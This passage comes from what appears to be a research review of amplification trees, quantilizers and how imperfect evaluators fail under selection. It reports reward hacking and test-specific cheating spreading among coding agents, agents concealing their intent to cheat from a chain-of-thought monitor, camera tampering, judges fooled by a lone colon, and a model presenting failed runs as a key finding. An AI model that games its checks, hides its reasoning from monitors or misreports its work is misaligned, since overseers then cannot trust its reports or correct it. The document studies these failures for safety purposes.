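Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general version of this objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room produces fluent replies in Chinese. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the person in it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese anyway. This has an awkward implication for values, because if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

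Christiano had described an amplification tree to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He thought a person's good intentions can only shape what that person understands, so if the bureaucracy as a whole understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions can't shape what it does with that knowledge.

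Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses how quickly the slope of the loss changes. He considered a series of workers who each start the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening. He saw no way for them to invent the method unless they were blindly operating a machine that did the inventing. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it in a design. Letting the workers disobey wouldn't help much. They could write a different symbol from the one the rules call for, but they couldn't tell whether the method was being used for good or evil.

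Christiano replied that he had never relied on the whole inheriting good behaviour from its parts. He wrote that "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", and that it results from particular optimization pressures. His plan was to begin with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed with Yudkowsky that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful optimization together, and said that amplification works only if people can avoid this.

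According to the reply, the problem lies in how the people are connected rather than in the people themselves. The tournament of plans shows that inspecting nodes one at a time can't establish that the connections between them add no harmful optimization. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about which kinds of thinking people can break into small pieces. He proposed settling this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

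They also disagreed about what would correct the tree if it went wrong. Christiano had compared amplification to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that improves by learning from its own searches. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won each game, which gives AlphaGo an outside standard. He imagined a network whose Go moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer, but which gets no information about who won. Training a second network to copy the first one's improved state, and then running the copy, leads only to the moves the original would eventually have settled on. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers in the end.

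### How limits on separate nodes combine

For quantilizing nodes, arithmetic shows how far restraint in the parts carries over to the whole. A node that picks from the top fraction q makes any answer at most 1/q times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. If n nodes each do this with independent random choices, the probability of any combination of answers rises by at most

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = (1/q)ⁿ.

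The same factor limits the expected hidden cost of the tree as a whole.

Suppose ten nodes each write one paragraph of an essay, choosing it at random from the most confident-sounding tenth of ordinary paragraphs. No single paragraph is unusual, since one in ten ordinary paragraphs sounds this confident. But if paragraphs vary independently, all ten paragraphs would sound this confident in only one ordinary essay in ten billion, and this tree writes such an essay every time. If an essay this confident throughout would mislead its reader, the limit on each node does not prevent this.

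To keep the combined factor to 100 over 100 nodes, each node needs q = 100^(−1/100), or about 0.955, so it can discard only the worst 4.5% of ordinary answers. Designers could get more out of the same factor by selecting once, over complete runs of the tree. Every node would answer as usual, and the designers would run the whole tree about 100 times and pick one run at random from the top 1%. This treats the full set of messages as a single answer, so no combination of messages becomes more than 100 times as likely, however many nodes there are.

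Suppose the quality of a run is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed contributions, one from each node. Selecting at every node with q = 0.955 raises the average by about 1.0 standard deviation of the total, while selecting once from the top 1% of complete runs raises it by about 2.7 standard deviations. Selecting among complete runs takes about 10,000 node answers instead of 105, and the evaluator has to judge whole runs, which may be too long for a person to read.

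The factor (1/q)ⁿ is a worst case for harms that depend on every node. When designers fix the questions in advance, a harm that depends on only k answers becomes at most (1/q)ᵏ times as likely.

| Answers that must combine to cause harm | Largest increase with q = 0.1 | Largest increase with q = 0.955 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 1.10 times |
| 10 | 10 billion times | 1.6 times |
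| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ times | 100 times |

If every harm comes from one bad answer acting alone, the risks simply add up. Suppose that a tree has 10,000 nodes with q = 0.1, and that a careful person gives a disastrous answer once in a billion questions. The total risk is then at most

10,000 × (1/0.1) × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/10,000.

With ordinary people at every node, it would be one in 100,000. Restraint carries over in this case because the tree is at most ten times as dangerous as its unselected version, however many nodes it has. But the rate of one in a billion has to hold for the questions that nodes receive. If selection at one node changes what the next node reads, the careful person's error rate on ordinary questions may no longer apply.

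### Counting over the whole process

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes one choice after another. Taylor also worked out a favourable special case, a sequence of independent games in which the scores and the hidden costs add up across games. Independent games resemble a tree whose nodes answer unrelated questions. In most useful trees, however, the answers to some questions determine which questions come next.

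Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, extended quantilizing to choices that do affect one another. Her setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a set of states, and its actions change the probabilities of reaching each state next. A policy π says which action to take, possibly at random, and σ is the policy of a trusted person. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less if the designers prefer. Every state has a known reward and an unknown penalty, which is never negative and averages at most 1 under the trusted policy. Kosoy looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, and proves that it is the one that maximizes

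average reward − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states s),

where η is the weight of the unknown penalty. The adversary's worst choice is to put the whole penalty on whichever state has become most over-represented, so the policy has to pay for its largest ratio.

The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula, because the ratio compares how often each state occurs in the whole process. Suppose an agent reaches a dangerous state only if ten choices in a row go a certain way, and an ordinary person makes each of those choices one time in ten. People then reach that state once in ten billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes every choice separately with q = 0.1 will reach it every time if the scores favour those choices. A policy that makes no state more than 100 times as common as it is for people will reach it at most once in 100 million attempts.

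Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, but it needs the list of states and the transition probabilities, which nobody has for a tree of people exchanging text. Kosoy's penalties also apply to single states. If the danger lies in a combination of messages, the state has to include all the earlier messages that matter, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of that record. So the risks add up when harm comes from individual messages and the designers limit how common each message becomes across the whole tree, but they multiply when harm comes from combinations and the limit applies only to one node at a time.

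How badly they multiply depends on whether the nodes' scores all push in the same direction. Kosoy discussed a related design in which an AI quantilizes over short stretches of time. A critic worried that it would pursue some distant goal, such as turning off the stars, through a series of steps that each look harmless to people. Kosoy answered that in each stretch the AI aims only for a situation that the user will judge to be good at the end of that stretch, so no distant goal links the stretches. The critic accepted this, but noted that the design relies heavily on those judgements. A tree is more exposed to this problem if its nodes score answers by how well they serve the top-level goal than if each node scores only the accuracy of the answer to its own small question. Even narrow scores can share a bias, though, such as the preference for confident paragraphs.

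### When one node's answer changes the next node's behaviour

Christiano's other group failure, the spread of whatever patterns nodes find convincing, can occur without any question about values. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with it, because they work on groups as well as individuals. But he had no good tools for analysing the problem and found it confusing.

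Vaid's experiments on cheating measured such spread directly. Every agent's instructions included a rule against cheating, which served as a node limit. The rule forbade special cases for the tests, so an agent broke it if, for example, it recognized the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer that the test expected.

In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Nothing in these networks marked a cheat as accepted. On the first of two problems, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat appeared, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were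 also linked to each other, although the experiment had little power to detect this difference. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated after three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These networks had no search over candidates, but they had selection, because the cheat was the only visible method that worked. Failure alone had some effect, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. Approval had a larger effect. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and had not been told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

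The most important result for combining limits is that cheating rises from 4% to 94% when the record contains an accepted cheat, because it shows how much a node's ordinary rate of bad answers depends on what it reads. If these agents quantilized with q = 0.1 and used the visible tests as their score, a node with an honest record would cheat 40% of the time, since only cheats pass and the limit allows a tenfold increase. Once an accepted cheat enters the record, the limit is irrelevant because the agents already cheat 94% of the time without quantilizing.

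Amplification trees could make this better or worse. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. If models more readily adopt text that resembles their own, a pattern could spread especially easily through a tree made of copies of one model. However, most of these agents used the same model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. By contrast, a node that works out 3 × 5019 has no faulty test to get past and sees no record of its siblings' work.

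Timing also made a large difference. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had not been marked as accepted, but 82% did if it had. Adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. This favours checking a helper's answer before any other node in the tree sees it. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread. Deletion would be simple in a tree, because a parent can discard an answer without mentioning it.

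Reports from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mostly have encouraged agents that had started to misbehave on their own. Vaid's randomized comparisons avoid this problem, because the agents did not choose what they saw.

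### Training as a search over models

Even if the tree stays within its limits, distillation adds another search, made up of many small updates to the model. A limit on each update can fail in the same way as a limit on each node. If no single update may make any answer more than 1.1 times as likely, 145 updates can still make an answer about a million times (1.1¹⁴⁵) as likely as it was at the start.

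A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a deliberate version of this. A model produces answers with known rewards, the answers go back into its training data, and the model then aims for the best of what it has recently seen. The typical reward rises over time, and the threshold for a good answer rises with it. The commenter suggested this as a way to start with research at the level of a pretty good biologist and improve on it without ever asking for superhuman research, but wasn't sure it would be safer.

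Arithmetic suggests that a limit on each round of training may not limit the result of many rounds. If a model learns perfectly from the top 10% of its own answers in each round, it gives the top 1% of the original distribution after two rounds and the top one in a million after six, although each round looks like a mild 0.1-quantilizer. A fooling answer that starts out at one in a million and always gets the top score becomes ten times as common in each round, and after six rounds the model gives nothing else. Real training is less exact. With 10,000 draws in the first round, there is about a 1% chance that this answer turns up, and the model may forget it or may generalize towards it from similar ones. Designers can prevent the compounding by setting the limit in every round relative to the original demonstrations instead of the previous model.

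Training can also change behaviour that nobody was scoring. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes earlier work at Anthropic in which language models trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks found ways to cheat, then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. If a node can exploit its training reward on even one kind of subquestion, it may therefore misbehave on other kinds too.

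Perfect imitation would avoid these problems, since an exact copy of a careful person has that person's faults and no others. Yudkowsky found this idea the most interesting part of Christiano's approach, but argued that its safety depends on how a real copy falls short. A copy that behaved just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower would be fairly safe, but if people merely can't tell the copy apart from a human, that offers no protection against anything they can't detect. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can test whether it solves the cube, but the test won't reveal whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

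Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He also pointed out that training a system only for one purpose can produce a system that pursues a different one. Natural selection, the standard example, favoured organisms that left more descendants, but it produced people who plan, search and compare options in pursuit of hundreds of other goals. A model that learns to match the tree could likewise search internally for outputs that serve its own goal. As long as giving the tree's answers also serves that goal, nobody reading the outputs will find a broken rule.

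Christiano didn't think the comparison with evolution showed how hard this is to prevent. Nothing in evolution was aimed at getting the goal right, whereas trainers can include situations where the intended goal conflicts with likely substitutes, or where the model seems to be unobserved. They can also use an overseer that is nearly as capable as the model, or more capable if amplification works. He compared the task to breeding animals for docility, which is much easier than breeding them to care about one precise and complicated thing. Another critic doubted that good behaviour would survive in extreme situations that nobody can test. Christiano replied that he suspected it could, but he wasn't confident.

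Reading a model's reasoning may reveal an internal search, but only if training doesn't teach the model to hide it. As Vaid recounts, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading coding agents' written reasoning. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimized strongly, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intent to cheat. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment can also develop when training penalizes only a model's final actions, and that it carries over to new tasks.

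A cap on probabilities has an advantage over a ban on search here because it limits the model's outputs, however the model produces them. If every answer stays within 100 times its ordinary probability on every question, the cost bound holds even for a model that searches internally. Confirming this by testing takes many samples. To be 95% confident that a model gives a certain kind of answer less than once in a million times, testers need about three million samples with no such answer, and the result covers only the kind of question they asked.

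Yudkowsky did a similar calculation for a dishonest model that predicts what people in the tree will say. He supposed that the tree sends a quadrillion messages and that corrupting a billion of them is enough to control the result. The model then needs to put only a millionth of its probability on bad messages, so each comparison with a real person's message counts against it by only one part in a million. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the model takes about seven million comparisons, each requiring a day of a person's thought. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

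## How much selection real evaluators withstand

How much search a tree can safely allow depends on how often its evaluators are wrong and how quickly selection finds their mistakes. Theory can't supply these numbers, so they have to be measured. Each available experiment tests a single evaluator under one kind of selection, not a full amplification tree, so the results apply most directly to one searching node or to the training that distils a tree.

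Every such experiment also needs a second, more reliable measure of quality that is not used for selection. Without one, researchers could not tell whether a rising score reflected better answers or better exploitation of the evaluator.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The standard early experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Gao and colleagues used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They selected for answers that a small model scored highly, and used the gold model to measure the true quality of those answers. They tested two methods of selection, keeping the best of up to 60,000 candidates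 and reinforcement learning.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the evaluator's own score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n;
- d × (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the damage builds up, and both depend on the evaluator. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the selected answer is no better than an unselected one. Since KL is the square of d, best-of-n loses all its benefit at four times the KL of its peak. For reinforcement learning the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4.

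If quality under best-of-n peaks at 100 candidates, where the usual formula gives a KL of 3.6, it would return to its starting level at a KL of about 14.5, which takes about 5 million candidates. Gao and colleagues did not test that far, but they chose their formula for best-of-n quality after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

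Larger evaluators withstood optimization better, but α and β changed only roughly logarithmically with evaluator size. More training data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, evaluators did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much fresh data improved it substantially.

A more capable generator did not exploit the evaluator any faster. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging for trees with capable nodes. But neither model could deliberately manipulate the evaluator, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

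The results are less encouraging for limits based on KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a KL budget that suits one method is a poor guide to the other. A KL penalty during training didn't improve quality at any given distance from the original model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, and designers would still have to know where to stop. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the finding about the penalty could depend on their training settings.

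Random error in the evaluator cannot explain why quality fell. If the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher-scoring answers would always be better on average. If quality and noise had equal variance, the expected gain in quality would be half the gain in score. For quality to fall, the evaluator's errors must get worse among the unusual answers that selection finds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the evaluator may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

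One remedy is to collect new judgements as the answers change and retrain the evaluator on them. Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that k rounds of this produce k times the gain of one round, if every round behaves like the first and stops at its own peak. They did not test this, and they noted that it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

The problem also occurs in training methods that adjust a language model directly to people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and might have made it worse.

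### How much data a long search needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one when they repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their evaluators had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each evaluator on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt.

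The highest gold score that an evaluator could reach grew extremely slowly, roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest evaluator, a curve of this shape explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The same pattern appeared when Aouad and colleagues made the gold model's judgements noisy enough to reverse a third of them.

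They explain the pattern with a simple model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the evaluator learns nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, then selection with a KL of K can improve the average answer by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

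More search helps only until K reaches the second term. After that, the evaluator provides no more information, and further selection can only exploit its errors. Even if every answer were relevant to every question (p = 1), using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise the limit on improvement by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

For a node that searches through a million candidates, K is about 12.8. By this formula, the search can make full use of its selection pressure only if the evaluator has learned from at least about 180,000 relevant comparisons. In practice, it may need many more. Aouad and colleagues show that evaluators can come near the limit by using a method that compares every pair in a fixed set of answers, so 300,000 comparisons rank only 774 answers.

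These peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to choose the best number of candidates for each evaluator. Designers of a real tree have no gold model, so they would have to guess that number.

### A cautious limit against best-of-8,192

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, which caps how much more likely any answer can become, did well in theory, and they also tested it against best-of-n on questions with known answers. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, generated the candidates, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters each served in turn as the evaluator. The questions came from GSM8K (primary school mathematics), MMLU (here, exam questions in mathematics and chemistry) and MATH (advanced mathematics problems). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini.

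| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, capped | MMLU, best of 8,192 | MMLU, capped | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

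With the weakest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose at first as the number of candidate answers grew, then fell, and at 8,192 candidates per question it was lower than with no search at all. The cap removed the loss but left almost no gain, because an evaluator this poor can do little to improve selection. With Llama-RM, the cap made practically no difference on any of the three tasks, and best-of-8,192 produced large improvements.

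So a cap is useful when the evaluator may be bad, and these results suggest that it does little harm when the evaluator is good. Huang and colleagues chose the best setting of the cap for each case but kept the number of candidates fixed, which favours their algorithm. Even so, many of the differences are not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues expect a clearer advantage on tasks where a grader checks the reasoning as well as the final answer.

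The evaluator mattered much more than the cap. On MATH, switching from OASST to Llama-RM raised the gain from about 3% to about 42%, while the cap never changed a result by more than 7 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably better evaluators, since the 7-billion-parameter model did much worse than the 3-billion one on MATH.

Another approach keeps best-of-n but adjusts how hard it selects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect score must eventually reduce quality. It proposes HedgeTune, which looks for the best setting before that point. It also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and comes very close to the best trade-off between score and KL. In its experiments, hedging clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation.

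### Quantilizers in simple games

Carey tested quantilizers directly in three simulated tasks where the score leaves out something important. In the first, a car must cross a hill to reach a finish line, but its score measures only how far to the right it is. In the second, a one-legged robot must hop forwards, but its score measures how far it leans forwards. The third is a pinball game where a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

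Agents trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximizers on true performance every time.

Quantilizers did not do so well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. At hopping, a 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, but larger values of q gained little. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball is the most surprising case, because it is the only one of the three where quantilizing gives the best guarantee under Carey's theory. Even the pinball score itself did not clearly improve as q got smaller.

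Limited data may be part of the reason. Carey notes that the theory assumes access to the whole base distribution, while a real quantilizer has only a sample of it and learns to copy that sample imperfectly. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations, but only about four of the 380 pinball games. A language model can generate as many ordinary answers as a node needs, so this problem should be smaller in a tree of models than in one that relies on human demonstrations.

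### Rating one step at a time

Limits on selection apply to single answers, but an agent can also exploit its evaluator through a multi-step plan. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the final reward also reinforces the test-writing step, so the model learns to write tests that are easy to pass.

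*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each step using only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the chances of success later on. The eventual result doesn't affect the credit for writing the tests. Easy tests then earn nothing extra unless the overseer mistakes them for good ones. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful.

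The MONA experiments included two-step tasks for language models, in which the first step could weaken the checks on the second or pass it hidden, encoded information. They also included a simple grid world in which an agent could tamper with the camera watching it. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to these tricks, and MONA prevented them even though the overseer could not detect them.

However, the agent also gives up good long-term plans if the overseer can't see their value in advance. The loss in performance depends on how far ahead the overseer can see, which is one reason to combine MONA with amplification. The method also doesn't stop a single answer from fooling the overseer. It replaces multi-step exploitation with single-step exploitation, which *MONA* describes as easier to deal with.

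In a tree, MONA would prevent training from rewarding a node for asking a question that steers other nodes towards a high score, unless the overseer approved of the question itself. This would address some of the searches that many nodes carry out together, but the one-in-a-million answer would need a different safeguard.

### Judges that accept a colon

Many evaluators are now general language models that judge whether an answer is correct, and some are easy to fool without any search. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted a response containing only punctuation, such as a single colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. The words "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, fooled two large open models, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 60% to 90% of the time.

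A careful person would almost never answer a question with a colon, so an imitator or a quantilizer would rarely produce one. Reinforcement learning against such a judge lacks this protection. Training against known tricks can help, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* presents reward models that resist the paper's own ten tricks much better than general models do. That leaves tricks outside that list. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes several, including JudgeDeceiver, which uses optimization to write instructions that manipulate a judge, and a method that sways safety judges by inserting emojis throughout a harmful answer.

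An evaluator can also fail when nobody is attacking it, because the work it judges has improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on an AI judge for real freelance projects, such as floor plans, jewellery designs and animations. Human graders had decided whether a paying client would accept each piece of work. The developers adjusted the judge until it accepted the same share of four older models' work as the graders had, around 3%. They then applied it to two newer models.

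| Model | Work that humans accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted | Smallest possible share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted everything the humans accepted, so the real share of mistakes may be higher. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to provide a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and current agents are weak at using 3D software. The judge therefore tends to have the same limitations as the models whose work it checks.

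This judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, though that doesn't mean it could pick out the best of many attempts by one model. The developers also found that results improved when a separate AI critic reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Moderate pressure from an imperfect evaluator can therefore produce better work, even when its verdicts are too generous to take at face value.

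Models are also unreliable judges of their own research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by hand on tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

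The Center for AI Safety says that agents also tend to be too optimistic about their own work, which is why the freelance tests used a separate critic. This optimism is a particular concern for a tree in which copies of one model both write and judge the answers.

### More computation for the same evaluator

One way to strengthen an evaluator is to let it compute for longer. The clearest test of whether this removes flaws comes from the board game Go, where the rules determine who wins and so provide an indisputable measure of quality. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network alone plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and the search makes it far stronger than any human.

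In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program only to beat KataGo. This first adversary won 99.9% of games against the network without search by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from losing in this way and left it about as strong as before. A new adversary beat the defended network in all 1,048 games. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe.

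Search helped KataGo against this second adversary, but not by much.

| KataGo's search per move | Strength against humans | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | About a top-100 European player | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | Much stronger than the best humans | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions | Far beyond the best humans | 72% |

The last figure is for the version without the rule about passing, but this adversary doesn't exploit passing, so the comparison should be roughly fair. About 2,400 times as much search reduced the adversary's share of wins by only a quarter. If the extra search had worked like a series of independent checks, each catching half of the remaining errors, five checks would have reduced that share to about 3%.

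The likely reason is that the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges a ring of stones, it will probably misjudge that ring in most continuations too, until the search looks far enough ahead to see the stones captured. Amplification, which Christiano compared to AlphaGo, has a similar structure. A person or model that finds a bad argument convincing may find it convincing again in each subquestion.

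The adversary could play against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as it needed to find a weakness, but a node inside a tree that draws only a few dozen ordinary answers does not have that opportunity. Distillation does provide that opportunity if the model trains for a long time against an evaluator that stays the same. Designers who then respond to doubtful answers by running more copies of that evaluator should expect improvements closer to KataGo's than to those from independent checks.

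## Which tasks become infeasible without strong search

The bound that makes a quantilizer safe also limits what it can achieve. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, whether it is harmful or brilliant. If an ordinary attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, adding up this bound over all the successful answers gives

chance of success ≤ p/q.

A better evaluator doesn't raise this cap. The last column below shows what a search through a million candidates would achieve with a perfect evaluator.

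| Chance that an ordinary attempt succeeds | Most that q = 0.1 allows | Most that q = 0.01 allows | Best of a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

A limit on search does not hurt performance on tasks that people often get right, but it rules out answers that careful people almost never produce, unless the amplification tree can reach them through steps that people often take.

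### Six steps with a one-in-ten chance each

Suppose that a problem has six steps and an ordinary attempt gets each one right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds once in a million times. But if someone can check each step separately, a node can make 50 tries at the first step, keep one that works, and go on to the next. The chance that 50 tries include a correct one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, so the tree gets all six steps right with probability

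(1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁶ ≈ 97%.

The table compares this with a search over complete answers. It assumes that one candidate in a million fools the evaluator in either case.

| | Complete answers | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed for a 97% chance of success | about 3.5 million | 300 |
| Candidates that each evaluator compares | about 3.5 million | 50 |
| Chance that a fooling candidate turns up | about 97% | about 0.03% |

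The tree as a whole still applies strong selection pressure, about 20 bits, making a correct solution nearly a million times as likely as in an ordinary attempt. But each evaluator compares only 50 candidates, so none faces all of that pressure alone. Harm that depends on a combination of steps remains a danger because the limits on separate nodes multiply. Six nodes with 50 candidates each allow 50⁶, or about 16 billion, combinations.

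Most of the reduction in search comes from being able to check each part separately. A lock with six dials has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. Without the clicks, knowing that the lock has six dials doesn't reduce the number of combinations the thief may have to try.

Tasks therefore differ in how much they lose under a limit.

| Kind of task | Example | Effect of a strict limit on search |
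|---|---|---|
| Splits into ordinary steps | Carrying out a known procedure a million times | Little loss, though the tree may need many nodes |
| Has answers that a computer can check exactly | Proving a given theorem | Potentially large loss, but strong search is tolerable |
| Depends on fallible judgement | Designing a transit system | Large loss if only a very rare answer will do |
| Rests on skill that people can't put into words | Translating a sentence | Loss of quality when nodes can't use the skill |

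Many real tasks are mixtures. A research project may include routine calculations, a theorem and a judgement about which question is worth asking.

### Tasks that split into ordinary steps

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two conditions for this kind of task. People must be able to identify the smaller parts of the task, and they must be able to do the smallest parts themselves. For instance, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts might be deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

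The five puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 meet these conditions by design. In one, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the task is to find where an item ends up after as many as 63 moves. To find an item's position after 40 moves, a node uses one subquestion to find where the item is after 20, then a second to find where an item starting from there would be after another 20. Repeated halving soon leads to single moves, which the node can look up. The training runs needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions per puzzle.

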